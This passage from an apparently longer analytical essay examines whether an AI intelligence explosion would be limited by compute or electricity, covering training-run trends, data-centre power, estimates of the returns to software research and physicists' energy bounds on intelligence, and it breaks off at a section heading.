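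Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and another year of fivefold growth would have brought the record to 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP. A year later, Epoch AI had recorded no estimate that large. Either growth in the largest training runs slowed, or companies did larger runs without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute. One guess, in the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, is 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and 2×10²⁸ for those of 2028. Under the same forecast, the 2028 models would be short of training data by a factor of 4.5, so some of that compute would be less useful than the scaling laws suggest.

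Data centers are easier to observe, because satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI supercomputer in early 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which needed about 300 megawatts. In September 2026 the largest was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that an Amazon site in New Carlisle, built for Anthropic, had passed it by November.

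| Site | Date | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus | early 2025 | about 300 MW (total) |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 824 MW |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 946 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | November 2026 | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, as planned | 2027 | 1,531 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, as planned | 2028 | 2,263 MW |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The 2026 figures are capacities, so actual use is lower, and they exclude cooling. Such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but the growth since Colossus is far too large to be explained by errors in the estimates.

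Computing capacity has grown faster than power. According to Epoch AI, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus had the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips in February 2025. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.5 million, which is 7.5 times the capacity for roughly three times the power. A developer using all of Colossus 2 for three months, at the 40% of peak speed assumed in the worked case, could do about 4.7×10²⁷ FLOP, nine times the estimate for Grok 4. This would use up to 2 terawatt-hours, not counting cooling. Several companies currently share the site.

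Even Colossus 2 may not be enough for the trend to continue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could need the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s within two years. At its full planned size, Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of only 1.8 million and cost an estimated $58 billion. Epoch AI expects growth in the laboratories' total compute to slow, because each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time a project takes.

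If most of the work is experiments, a developer's total computing capacity matters more than the size of its largest site. The combined capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold over those two years, and that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. In practice, Sandberg's huge project has turned out to be a company that runs thousands of jobs at once in many data centres.

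All this growth has produced steady progress, but no explosion. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a new high of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

If training compute were the only cause of this progress, and 14 points took a fivefold increase, doubling the pace to 28 points a year would take a 25-fold increase every year. More efficient chips would offset a little of this. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites an estimate that leading AI supercomputers do 1.34 times as much work per joule each year. Starting from 0.4 terawatt-hours, which lies between the two estimates for Grok 4, the largest run would need about 21 terawatt-hours after three years at the present pace. At the doubled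 pace it would need about 2,600, more than a tenth of the world electricity production that Sandberg cited. An explosion that depended on scale alone would therefore outgrow its electricity supply within a few years. Better software has also contributed, so the assumption is too strong, but the calculation shows why a supporter of scale should expect progress either to use a very large amount of energy or to slow down soon.

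### Why moving data costs energy

Sandberg expected a large deep-learning project to use a lot of energy partly because it would move so much data. A chip sends a bit by changing the voltage on a wire, which requires charging the wire. This takes energy CV², where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Capacitance grows with length, so sending a bit twice as far takes about twice the energy. A multiplying circuit is a small fraction of a millimetre across, while the memory that holds a model's parameters is centimetres away and another chip may be metres away.

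Moving a 16-bit number 20 millimetres, most of the way across a large chip, takes roughly as much energy as 14 operations on an H100. This estimate assumes that a wire on the chip has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre and works at 0.8 volts, so each change from low to high takes 0.13 picojoules per millimetre (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). With random data, about a quarter of the bits need such a change, so the move takes about 10 picojoules. An H100 at full speed uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation, including much of the data movement inside the chip. Fetching the number from separate memory takes more energy, because the chip must also read the memory cells and drive the connections between the chip and the memory.

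Developers reduce the energy needed to move data by using each number many times after fetching it. In training, a chip can fetch a parameter once and apply it to many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that their largest models trained best on batches of one to two million tokens. But developers have to spread such a batch over many chips, which must exchange results before the next batch. Running a finished model for one user allows much less reuse because the model produces its reply one token at a time. The chip uses each parameter it fetches for only one multiplication and one addition, which take about 1.4 picojoules at the H100's rate. Fetching the parameter takes at least several times as much energy. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so that one fetch serves all of them.

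A chip also wastes energy while it waits for data, because it still draws power. In the worked training run, lost speed and overheads such as cooling raised energy use to 3.5 picojoules per useful operation, five times the H100's figure at full speed.

Newer hardware uses less energy per operation. Colossus 2 has about 630 watts of capacity for each H100-equivalent, or 0.64 picojoules per operation at peak speed, including the rest of the server. An H100 with its share of the server uses 1.3 picojoules. Both figures depend on Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power and chips, but a halving is plausible over two chip generations. Data movement uses a lot of energy in large projects, but the energy figures for training already include it, so it shouldn't be added again.

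### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have found two more uses for computation. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model has to write out every attempt token by token, so a large part of this training has the same energy problem as answering a single user. A failed attempt takes as much computation as a successful one of the same length.

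Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, the later phase that includes reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, new techniques produced "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. It cites one estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to the same level in eight months. After that, each further tripling would greatly increase the whole training budget, so Epoch AI didn't expect the rapid growth to last much more than a year.

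The reasoning itself takes computation every time someone uses the model. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a 500-token reply from a model with 100 billion parameters takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, the same as Ostrovsky's estimate for a free chatbot's reply. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 4×10¹⁵ FLOP, some 40 times as much. Ostrovsky puts the short reply at 0.6 watt-hours, so the long one would take about 25 watt-hours if energy rose in proportion. An automated researcher would presumably spend most of its time reasoning at length like this.

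Both techniques fit Sutton's prediction well, since reinforcement learning is a form of learning and long reasoning resembles search. They also appear to have sped up progress, as the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The gain began with a new idea, so it could also be cited as evidence that an intelligence explosion mainly needs a few insights. But the idea was a way to make good use of more computation, and each successful use has increased the demand for chips.

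### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the hardest evidence for this view to explain. OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Previous generations had each increased training compute about a hundredfold, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

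Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training. By its rough estimate, the new reasoning techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be replaced by one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of better post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more time and more problems to train on than it had, while competitors were catching up. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. So GPT-4.5 could match the scaling trend and still be a poor use of money.

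OpenAI's reversal was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. The developers with the largest runs often didn't have the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals.

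Supporters of scale can reply that the comparison counts only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more computation in total than GPT-4.5. Chips also became cheaper, and if each dollar bought 1.5 times as much computation, OpenAI's research compute grew about 2.7-fold. These figures come from press reports of the company's projections, but they would have to be badly wrong for its research compute to have shrunk.

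Counting only the final training run can also leave out computation that a developer used on another model. A large model can write training data for a smaller one, or the smaller one can learn to imitate it directly. The newsletter *Gradient Updates* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the compute used to train that model. Every later use of the method saves compute, but someone had to train the larger model first.

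Epoch AI also regards the reversal as temporary. Post-training initially used so little compute that developers could multiply it at little expense, but they can't do that again once it makes up a large part of the budget. In September 2025, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a reliable estimate of its training compute would test the prediction.

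The reply holds for a company's total computation, but not for the stronger claim that every advance needs a larger training run, which GPT-5 contradicts. It also doesn't show that more computation caused the progress. OpenAI's total compute grew in each of these years, but so did its staff, its data and its knowledge of what works, and nobody knows how much progress it would have made with the chips it had in 2024. According to the *Gradient Updates* article, better training data probably explains why capabilities rose over the previous year with little growth in training compute. Some of that data took computation to produce, but the published figures don't show how much.

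## The case for better software on a fixed stock of chips

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute because OpenAI's researchers had found better ways to train it. If AI systems did that kind of research themselves, a company might reach superintelligence without adding chips. People who hold this view expect the power draw to be high from the start, because the AI systems doing the research would run in some of the world's largest data centres, but they see no need for it to grow. Like Yudkowsky, they expect AI systems to rewrite their own code long before new chips arrive. Unlike him, they expect the process to start from very large-scale deep learning.

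Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by about 2027 the world would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human AI researchers, and that they would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He estimated that algorithms were already improving by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, so a decade of progress would multiply effective compute by 100,000. He assumed that a million times as much research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because the researchers would have to share a limited supply of compute for experiments.

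This scenario involves a lot of hardware. Aschenbrenner expected training clusters alone to have the capacity of more than 10 million A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, and he expected far more capacity for inference. Ten million A100s equal about 3.2 million H100s, which would draw roughly 2 gigawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens if the stock of chips stays fixed once AI systems can do every task in AI research. Research speeds up at once, because a company with enough chips to train a leading model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. In their analysis, a single number determines whether research then keeps getting faster.

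### When research speeds itself up

Eth and Davidson illustrate the idea with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time, but progress slows because the number of papers needed triples.

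If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the whole infinite series is over after eight months. The doublings speed up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time, because the workforce also doubles each time.

To put this in general terms, let A be the level of software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, and let S be all the research done so far. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times A doubles when S doubles:

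A = S^r

For A to double, S has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If AI systems do all the research, the rate of research is proportional to A, so it has doubled in the meantime. Each doubling of A then takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress slows down if r is below 1, stays at a constant exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and speeds up if r is above 1. In the example with papers, r is 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.71 in the accelerating one.

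This definition uses one scale for two kinds of improvement, since better software can either run more copies on the same chips or make each copy more capable. Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. That conversion is hard to measure, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two kinds of improvement separately. Under its approach, an explosion happens only if the smaller of the two returns exceeds 1.

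### The energy used by a fixed stock

The table assumes a constant power draw of 1 gigawatt, slightly more than the capacity of Colossus 2. It also assumes that the first doubling takes three months, which is the recent pace of software progress according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
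|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 1.19 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Software gain in the first year, on 8.8 TWh | 9.5-fold | 31-fold | series already over |
| Length of the whole series | endless | 2.3 years | 10 months |
| Energy for the whole series | no limit | 20 TWh | 7.5 TWh |

This arithmetic is illustrative, because physical limits would stop real software from doubling infinitely many times. Stopping early would make little difference to the energy used, since the later doublings are so short. At r = 1.2, the first 20 doublings, a millionfold gain, use 18 of the 20 terawatt-hours. That is about what OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 would use in a year at full load.

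On a fixed stock of chips, a faster explosion uses less energy because the chips draw the same power for a shorter time. By contrast, if progress came from scale alone, doubling its pace would multiply the energy of the largest run more than a hundredfold within three years. An explosion on existing chips could also add almost nothing to the world's electricity use, since companies that own such expensive chips would probably keep them busy anyway.

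However, somebody first has to train a system that can automate research. Forethought assumes, very roughly, that this takes 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the estimate for Grok 4. The training run would use about 10 terawatt-hours at H100 efficiency, or perhaps half that on newer hardware. It could therefore use as much energy as the entire series at r = 2.

The table also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research. Forethought uses a more cautious formula, in which each doubling takes

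2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. Forethought sets it at about 0.3. Researchers duplicate one another's work, which reduces the exponent from 1 to 0.6, and half of progress depends on compute for experiments, which isn't growing, so the exponent halves again. With p at 0.3, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 23%.

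At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 97% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took three months, the whole series of doublings would last 7.3 years and use 64 terawatt-hours. But Forethought expects software progress to become about eight times faster as soon as AI systems take over the research. The first doubling would then take 11 days, and the series would last 11 months and use 8 terawatt-hours.

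### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast total research effort grew. The data are poor, and Epoch AI notes in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that few fields have frequent measurements. Eth and Davidson put most weight on Epoch AI's study of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The study's median estimate of r is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

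Epoch AI's central estimates of r for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard form of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson give a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, based on algorithms becoming 28% more efficient in a typical year while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

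Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these studies leave out. Better fine-tuning and better ways of using a model multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and could double r. New capabilities could double it again. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4 under past conditions, when researchers had more compute every year. For a fixed stock of chips, they reduce it to 0.5 to 2. They think an explosion is reasonably likely, but they aren't confident.

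Forethought adjusts the same starting figure step by step:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Up, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Up, for improvements after the main phase of training | 4 |
| Down, because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Down, because researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
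| Down, because software research will have become harder by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that r is above 1. The steps are reasonable, but small changes to them can reverse the conclusion. In the first upward adjustment, Forethought doubles r as a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead would make the final figure almost exactly 1.

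A bigger disagreement is over how much to reduce r because compute for experiments stops growing. Forethought cuts it by a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, cut their own estimates by two thirds, which puts all of them below 1.

Before that cut, Ho and Whitfill's estimates fell on both sides of 1. Using published papers to measure research effort, they found central values above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. In natural logarithms, software efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. With compute weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, research effort grew at 1.15 a year. Dividing software growth by effort growth gives an r of about 0.96.

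Neither measure is good. Counting language papers misses discoveries from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's resources leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r could be higher.

Aschenbrenner had made a cruder calculation of this kind. Algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while the number of people doing relevant work at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold, which implies an r of 2. He compared staff numbers at two dates instead of adding up the work done in between, and he ignored the growth in compute over the same period.

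Faster software progress would also raise the estimates of r. Earlier work assumed a threefold gain a year, while Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is tenfold. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings and threefold is 1.6, so using his figure would roughly double r if the estimate of research effort stays the same. But he thinks some of the measured progress came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out. He leans against an explosion, and gives about a 15% chance to Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude of progress in a year.

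Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which still rest on the same paper counts and have central values of 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea now has support from prominent researchers and from inside the companies.

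Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that AI progress would be self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that the present figure is around 9% and rising. This is a rough measurement of people working with AI tools, so it doesn't rule out an r above 1 once AI systems do all the work. But it does suggest that the rapid progress of recent years isn't yet an explosion of this kind.

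### Three years of progress in one

Forethought forecasts that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, with about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. A year of progress here means the combined gains from better software and more compute in a typical recent year, half of which Forethought attributes to software. With compute fixed, all progress has to come from software, so making three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

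The forecast comes from simulations that randomly draw values for the uncertain quantities, including how much faster software progress becomes at the moment of full automation. Forethought defines full automation as the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The available labour then increases 900-fold, but compute for experiments stays the same.

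In a simple economic model, thinking 30 times faster multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by a further 30^0.3, or 2.8, because some of them duplicate work. Together these make progress about 15 times faster. Five AI researchers gave varied answers to a survey, which work out to a speedup of about tenfold for software. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because less capable AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

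This initial speed-up seems to account for nearly all of the one-year forecast. If progress jumped to its new pace and stayed there, fitting three years of progress into one would require a speed-up of at least six, which has a 60% chance under Forethought's assumed range. Fitting in ten years would require a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17% chance. In the full simulations, the chances are 57% and 18%, because the runs that accelerate and those that slow down roughly balance out over a year.

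Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. Forethought gives a 41% chance that three years of progress will fit into four months, while the initial speed-up alone would give about 21%. So someone who thinks r is below 1 should doubt the most sudden scenarios, but could still accept much of the one-year forecast. Eth and Davidson similarly argue that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, even though each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Electricity use hardly depends on which of these happens, because running at 1 gigawatt for a year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours either way.

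A more practical objection is that new systems take months to train. If every generation needed a three-month training run, research could not speed up indefinitely, however good the researchers were. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each gain to shorten runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut the length of its runs to a third and still increase effective compute tenfold. It could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

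When Forethought changed its simulations so that training time halved whenever the pace of progress doubled, the results barely changed. But the simulation assumes companies can keep shortening their training runs, and Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much the delay from training would matter. A shorter run on the same chips also uses proportionally less energy.

### How far software can improve

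Software can't improve forever. Aschenbrenner pointed out that an improvement of 25 orders of magnitude would mean training a system like GPT-4 with fewer than ten operations. But he thought five orders of magnitude were plausible, because researchers had made that much progress in the previous decade and current methods were still crude.

Forethought makes a more detailed estimate, using human learning as an intermediate point. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP and that training the first system to automate research would take 10²⁸. If the system and a human were equally good at research when running on the same amount of computation, training efficiency could improve by four orders of magnitude before it matched human learning. Because both figures are uncertain, Forethought uses a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

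Training at human efficiency would take about 1 gigawatt-hour on H100s. A supporter of this view could therefore agree with Byrnes that intelligence needs very little computation, and disagree only about how researchers will reach that efficiency.

Forethought then lists ways in which machines might learn more efficiently than people:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
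| Far more data than a person can take in during a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

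Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this total equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

The largest item is also one of the most speculative. The Chinchilla study's rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but, at one piece of data per second for 30 years, takes in only about 10⁹ pieces. If the brain followed the same rule, a smaller network trained on more data could match it with about 1/30,000 of the training compute. But nobody knows whether the brain follows this rule, and its design may suit small amounts of data much better than a language model's does.

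The total is also far beyond any improvement on record. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or just under three orders of magnitude. Even the low end of Forethought's range is more than a thousand times larger than that. The comparison isn't exact, because Forethought estimates how much more capable a system could become on the same training compute, while the GPT-2 figure measures savings at a fixed level of ability. Still, it is a reason to lean towards the lower half of the range.

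Software progress could also slow long before it reaches the limit. Forethought assumes that r falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. With a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of the range, progress would stop accelerating after less than two orders of magnitude of improvement. Forethought concedes that this assumption could be badly wrong, since r might stay high until close to the limit or fall sharply well before it.

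### What more chips would add

Companies will presumably keep buying chips when AI systems take over research. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is more likely in practice than their analysis of fixed hardware implies. More chips would speed up progress, but steady growth in chips doesn't by itself make progress explosive.

Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is a sum:

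growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of physical compute

In an explosion, the rate on the left has to keep rising. If physical compute doubles every year, its growth rate is high but constant, so it contributes the same amount to that rate each year. Any acceleration then has to come from software, and whether software accelerates still depends on r.

More chips can also speed up software progress by running more AI researchers, but the threshold for r stays at 1. If research effort is proportional to software multiplied by physical compute, and r is below 1, software settles into steady growth at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute. At r = 0.8, software grows four times as fast as compute, so if physical compute doubled every year, software would double four times a year, a 16-fold annual gain. This growth would be extremely fast, but it would slow down once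 the company stopped adding chips.

The value of r therefore affects how much electricity an explosion needs, as well as how fast it goes. If r is above 1, an explosion can run on existing chips and power stations, at least until software nears its limits. If r is below 1, progress can stay fast only while physical compute keeps growing, and power draw must grow too unless chips become more efficient at the same rate. Chips would add to the acceleration only if their growth sped up, for example because AI was improving chip design and production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this wider kind of feedback.

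## Whether physics sets a high energy price on intelligence

The views above all assume that a machine could match human intelligence with the power a data centre could supply. Some scientists disagree, arguing that a superintelligent machine would need more power than whole countries generate, in which case neither new nor old chips could start an intelligence explosion.

### Krauss's estimate and the Erasi equation

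In *What, Me Worry?*, the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, or at least about half of humanity's total power use. The brain uses about 10 watts, so computers were less energy-efficient by a factor of 10¹², or 40 doublings. If their efficiency doubled every three years, they would catch up in 120 years. Krauss saw no other obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine.

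Krauss didn't explain where the 10 terawatts came from. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, tried working backwards from the figure. If each operation takes a nanojoule, 10 terawatts would power 10²² operations a second, more than most estimates of what the brain does. Krauss's rate of progress was also too slow. The Titan X, a graphics card of that period, used 0.04 nanojoules per operation, and the H100 at full speed uses about a fifty-seventh of that. Efficiency had therefore doubled nearly six times by 2023, when Krauss's rate would have given fewer than three doublings, though part of the gain came from using less precise numbers.

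Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, made a more detailed argument. They call their formula the Erasi equation, for the energy requirement of artificial superintelligence:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| E(brain), power of one human brain | 12 W | estimates of brain energy use |
| f, the brain's efficiency advantage over computers | 2.7×10¹³ | a detailed simulation of brain tissue |
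| G, number of people the machine must match | 8×10⁹ | world population |
| s, margin by which it must beat them | 3 | human brain size relative to a chimpanzee's |

The result is 7.8×10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. If the machine only has to beat one person, G is 1 and the result is 9.7×10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan called this a "hard limit" in an earlier version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*. In the published article, they make a milder claim and accept that hardware more like living tissue might avoid the problem.

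The energy needed depends almost entirely on f. If f were 1, a machine that beat one person would need 36 watts, and one that beat all of humanity would need 290 gigawatts, a quarter of US electricity generating capacity.

Stiefel and Coggan based f on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took a computer more than eight hours at 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one second of its activity would take 7.8×10¹³ joules, compared with the 12 joules the brain uses. That ratio is 6.5×10¹², a quarter of the published f, apparently because of an arithmetic error. By their reasoning, superintelligence would still need too much energy to be feasible even with the corrected figure.

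The bigger problem is that f measures the energy a computer needs to imitate brain tissue, which may have little to do with the energy it needs to do the same job. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation and that clever code can't reduce that amount. They guess that leaving out precise biological detail would save a factor of about 1,000, which is far too little. They compare the machine to a car and the brain to an ox, since pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work either way.

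Physicists can calculate the minimum work needed to haul a cart up a hill, but nobody has a similar figure for proving a theorem. Sandberg estimates that adding up a thousand numbers takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. A brain running on 20 watts uses 72,000 joules in an hour, while a processor drawing 100 watts for ten microseconds uses a thousandth of a joule. The brain therefore uses about 70 million times as much energy on this task.

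The brain does better on harder tasks, but its known advantage is far smaller than f. The roboticist Alan Winfield reports in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence* that AlphaGo used around 50,000 times as much energy as Lee Sedol's body when it beat him at Go in 2016. That implies AlphaGo drew some 5 megawatts, which seems high, but even a ratio of 50,000 is 500 million times smaller than f.

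### What 20 watts allows

Sandberg's main reply to Krauss is that an AI built from scratch may work differently from a brain, so the energy needed to run or imitate a brain is a poor guide to what the AI would need. He uses the brain only as proof that a system can think at a human level on about 20 watts. This shows that physics permits such efficiency, but not that silicon chips can achieve it or that engineers will find out how.

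Sandberg gives several reasons to think a machine needn't work the way neurons do. One standard model of a neuron takes 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond. Another, which ignores the individual ion currents, takes 13 and may behave well enough. The brain also uses about 38% of its energy to keep its cells at their resting voltage and 13% to produce the electrical spikes that carry signals, and a machine may not need to do either. And the brain can't directly perform some useful calculations, such as those that adjust every connection in an artificial network at once.

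Physics does set a minimum price for one kind of step. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin:

kT ln 2 = 1.38×10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0×10⁻²¹ J

20 W ÷ 3.0×10⁻²¹ J ≈ 7×10²¹ bit erasures per second

So the brain can't erase more than about 7×10²¹ bits a second. Sandberg's limit is more than twice as high because his figure for the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, 1.3×10⁻²¹ joules, is too low.

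This ceiling counts against the Erasi equation. If the Blue Brain computer ran at its rated speed, simulating a second of human brain activity the same way would take about 4×10²³ FLOP. Even if each FLOP erased only one bit, the simulation would erase about 60 times as many bits as the ceiling allows. Large computers rarely reach their rated speed, which weakens the comparison, but an ordinary chip also erases far more than one bit per FLOP. Most of the simulation's work is therefore probably overhead from imitating biology on a digital computer. The brain could exceed the ceiling only by computing reversibly, without erasing bits, and Stiefel and Coggan themselves doubt that reversible computing could be fast enough for a superintelligence.

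The ceiling is only an upper limit, and thinking may require far less. Sandberg also estimates how much information the brain loses, using a simple model in which each neuron spike loses about one bit. With 10¹¹ neurons firing about once a second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits a second, which takes 3×10⁻¹⁰ watts at the Landauer minimum. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound. It is nearly eleven orders of magnitude below 20 watts, and thermodynamics alone doesn't determine where in that range the power needed for human-level thought must fall.

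Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, derives a general bound of this kind:

power per unit of intelligence ≥ (kT ln 2 × F) ÷ (α × τ)

F is the factor by which real hardware wastes energy, τ is the length of time, and α is the most intelligence a system can get from each irreversible operation. Perrier assumes that such a maximum exists. Nobody has measured α, so the bound gives no figure in watts. A better algorithm would raise α and so lower the bound.

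### How much computation the brain does

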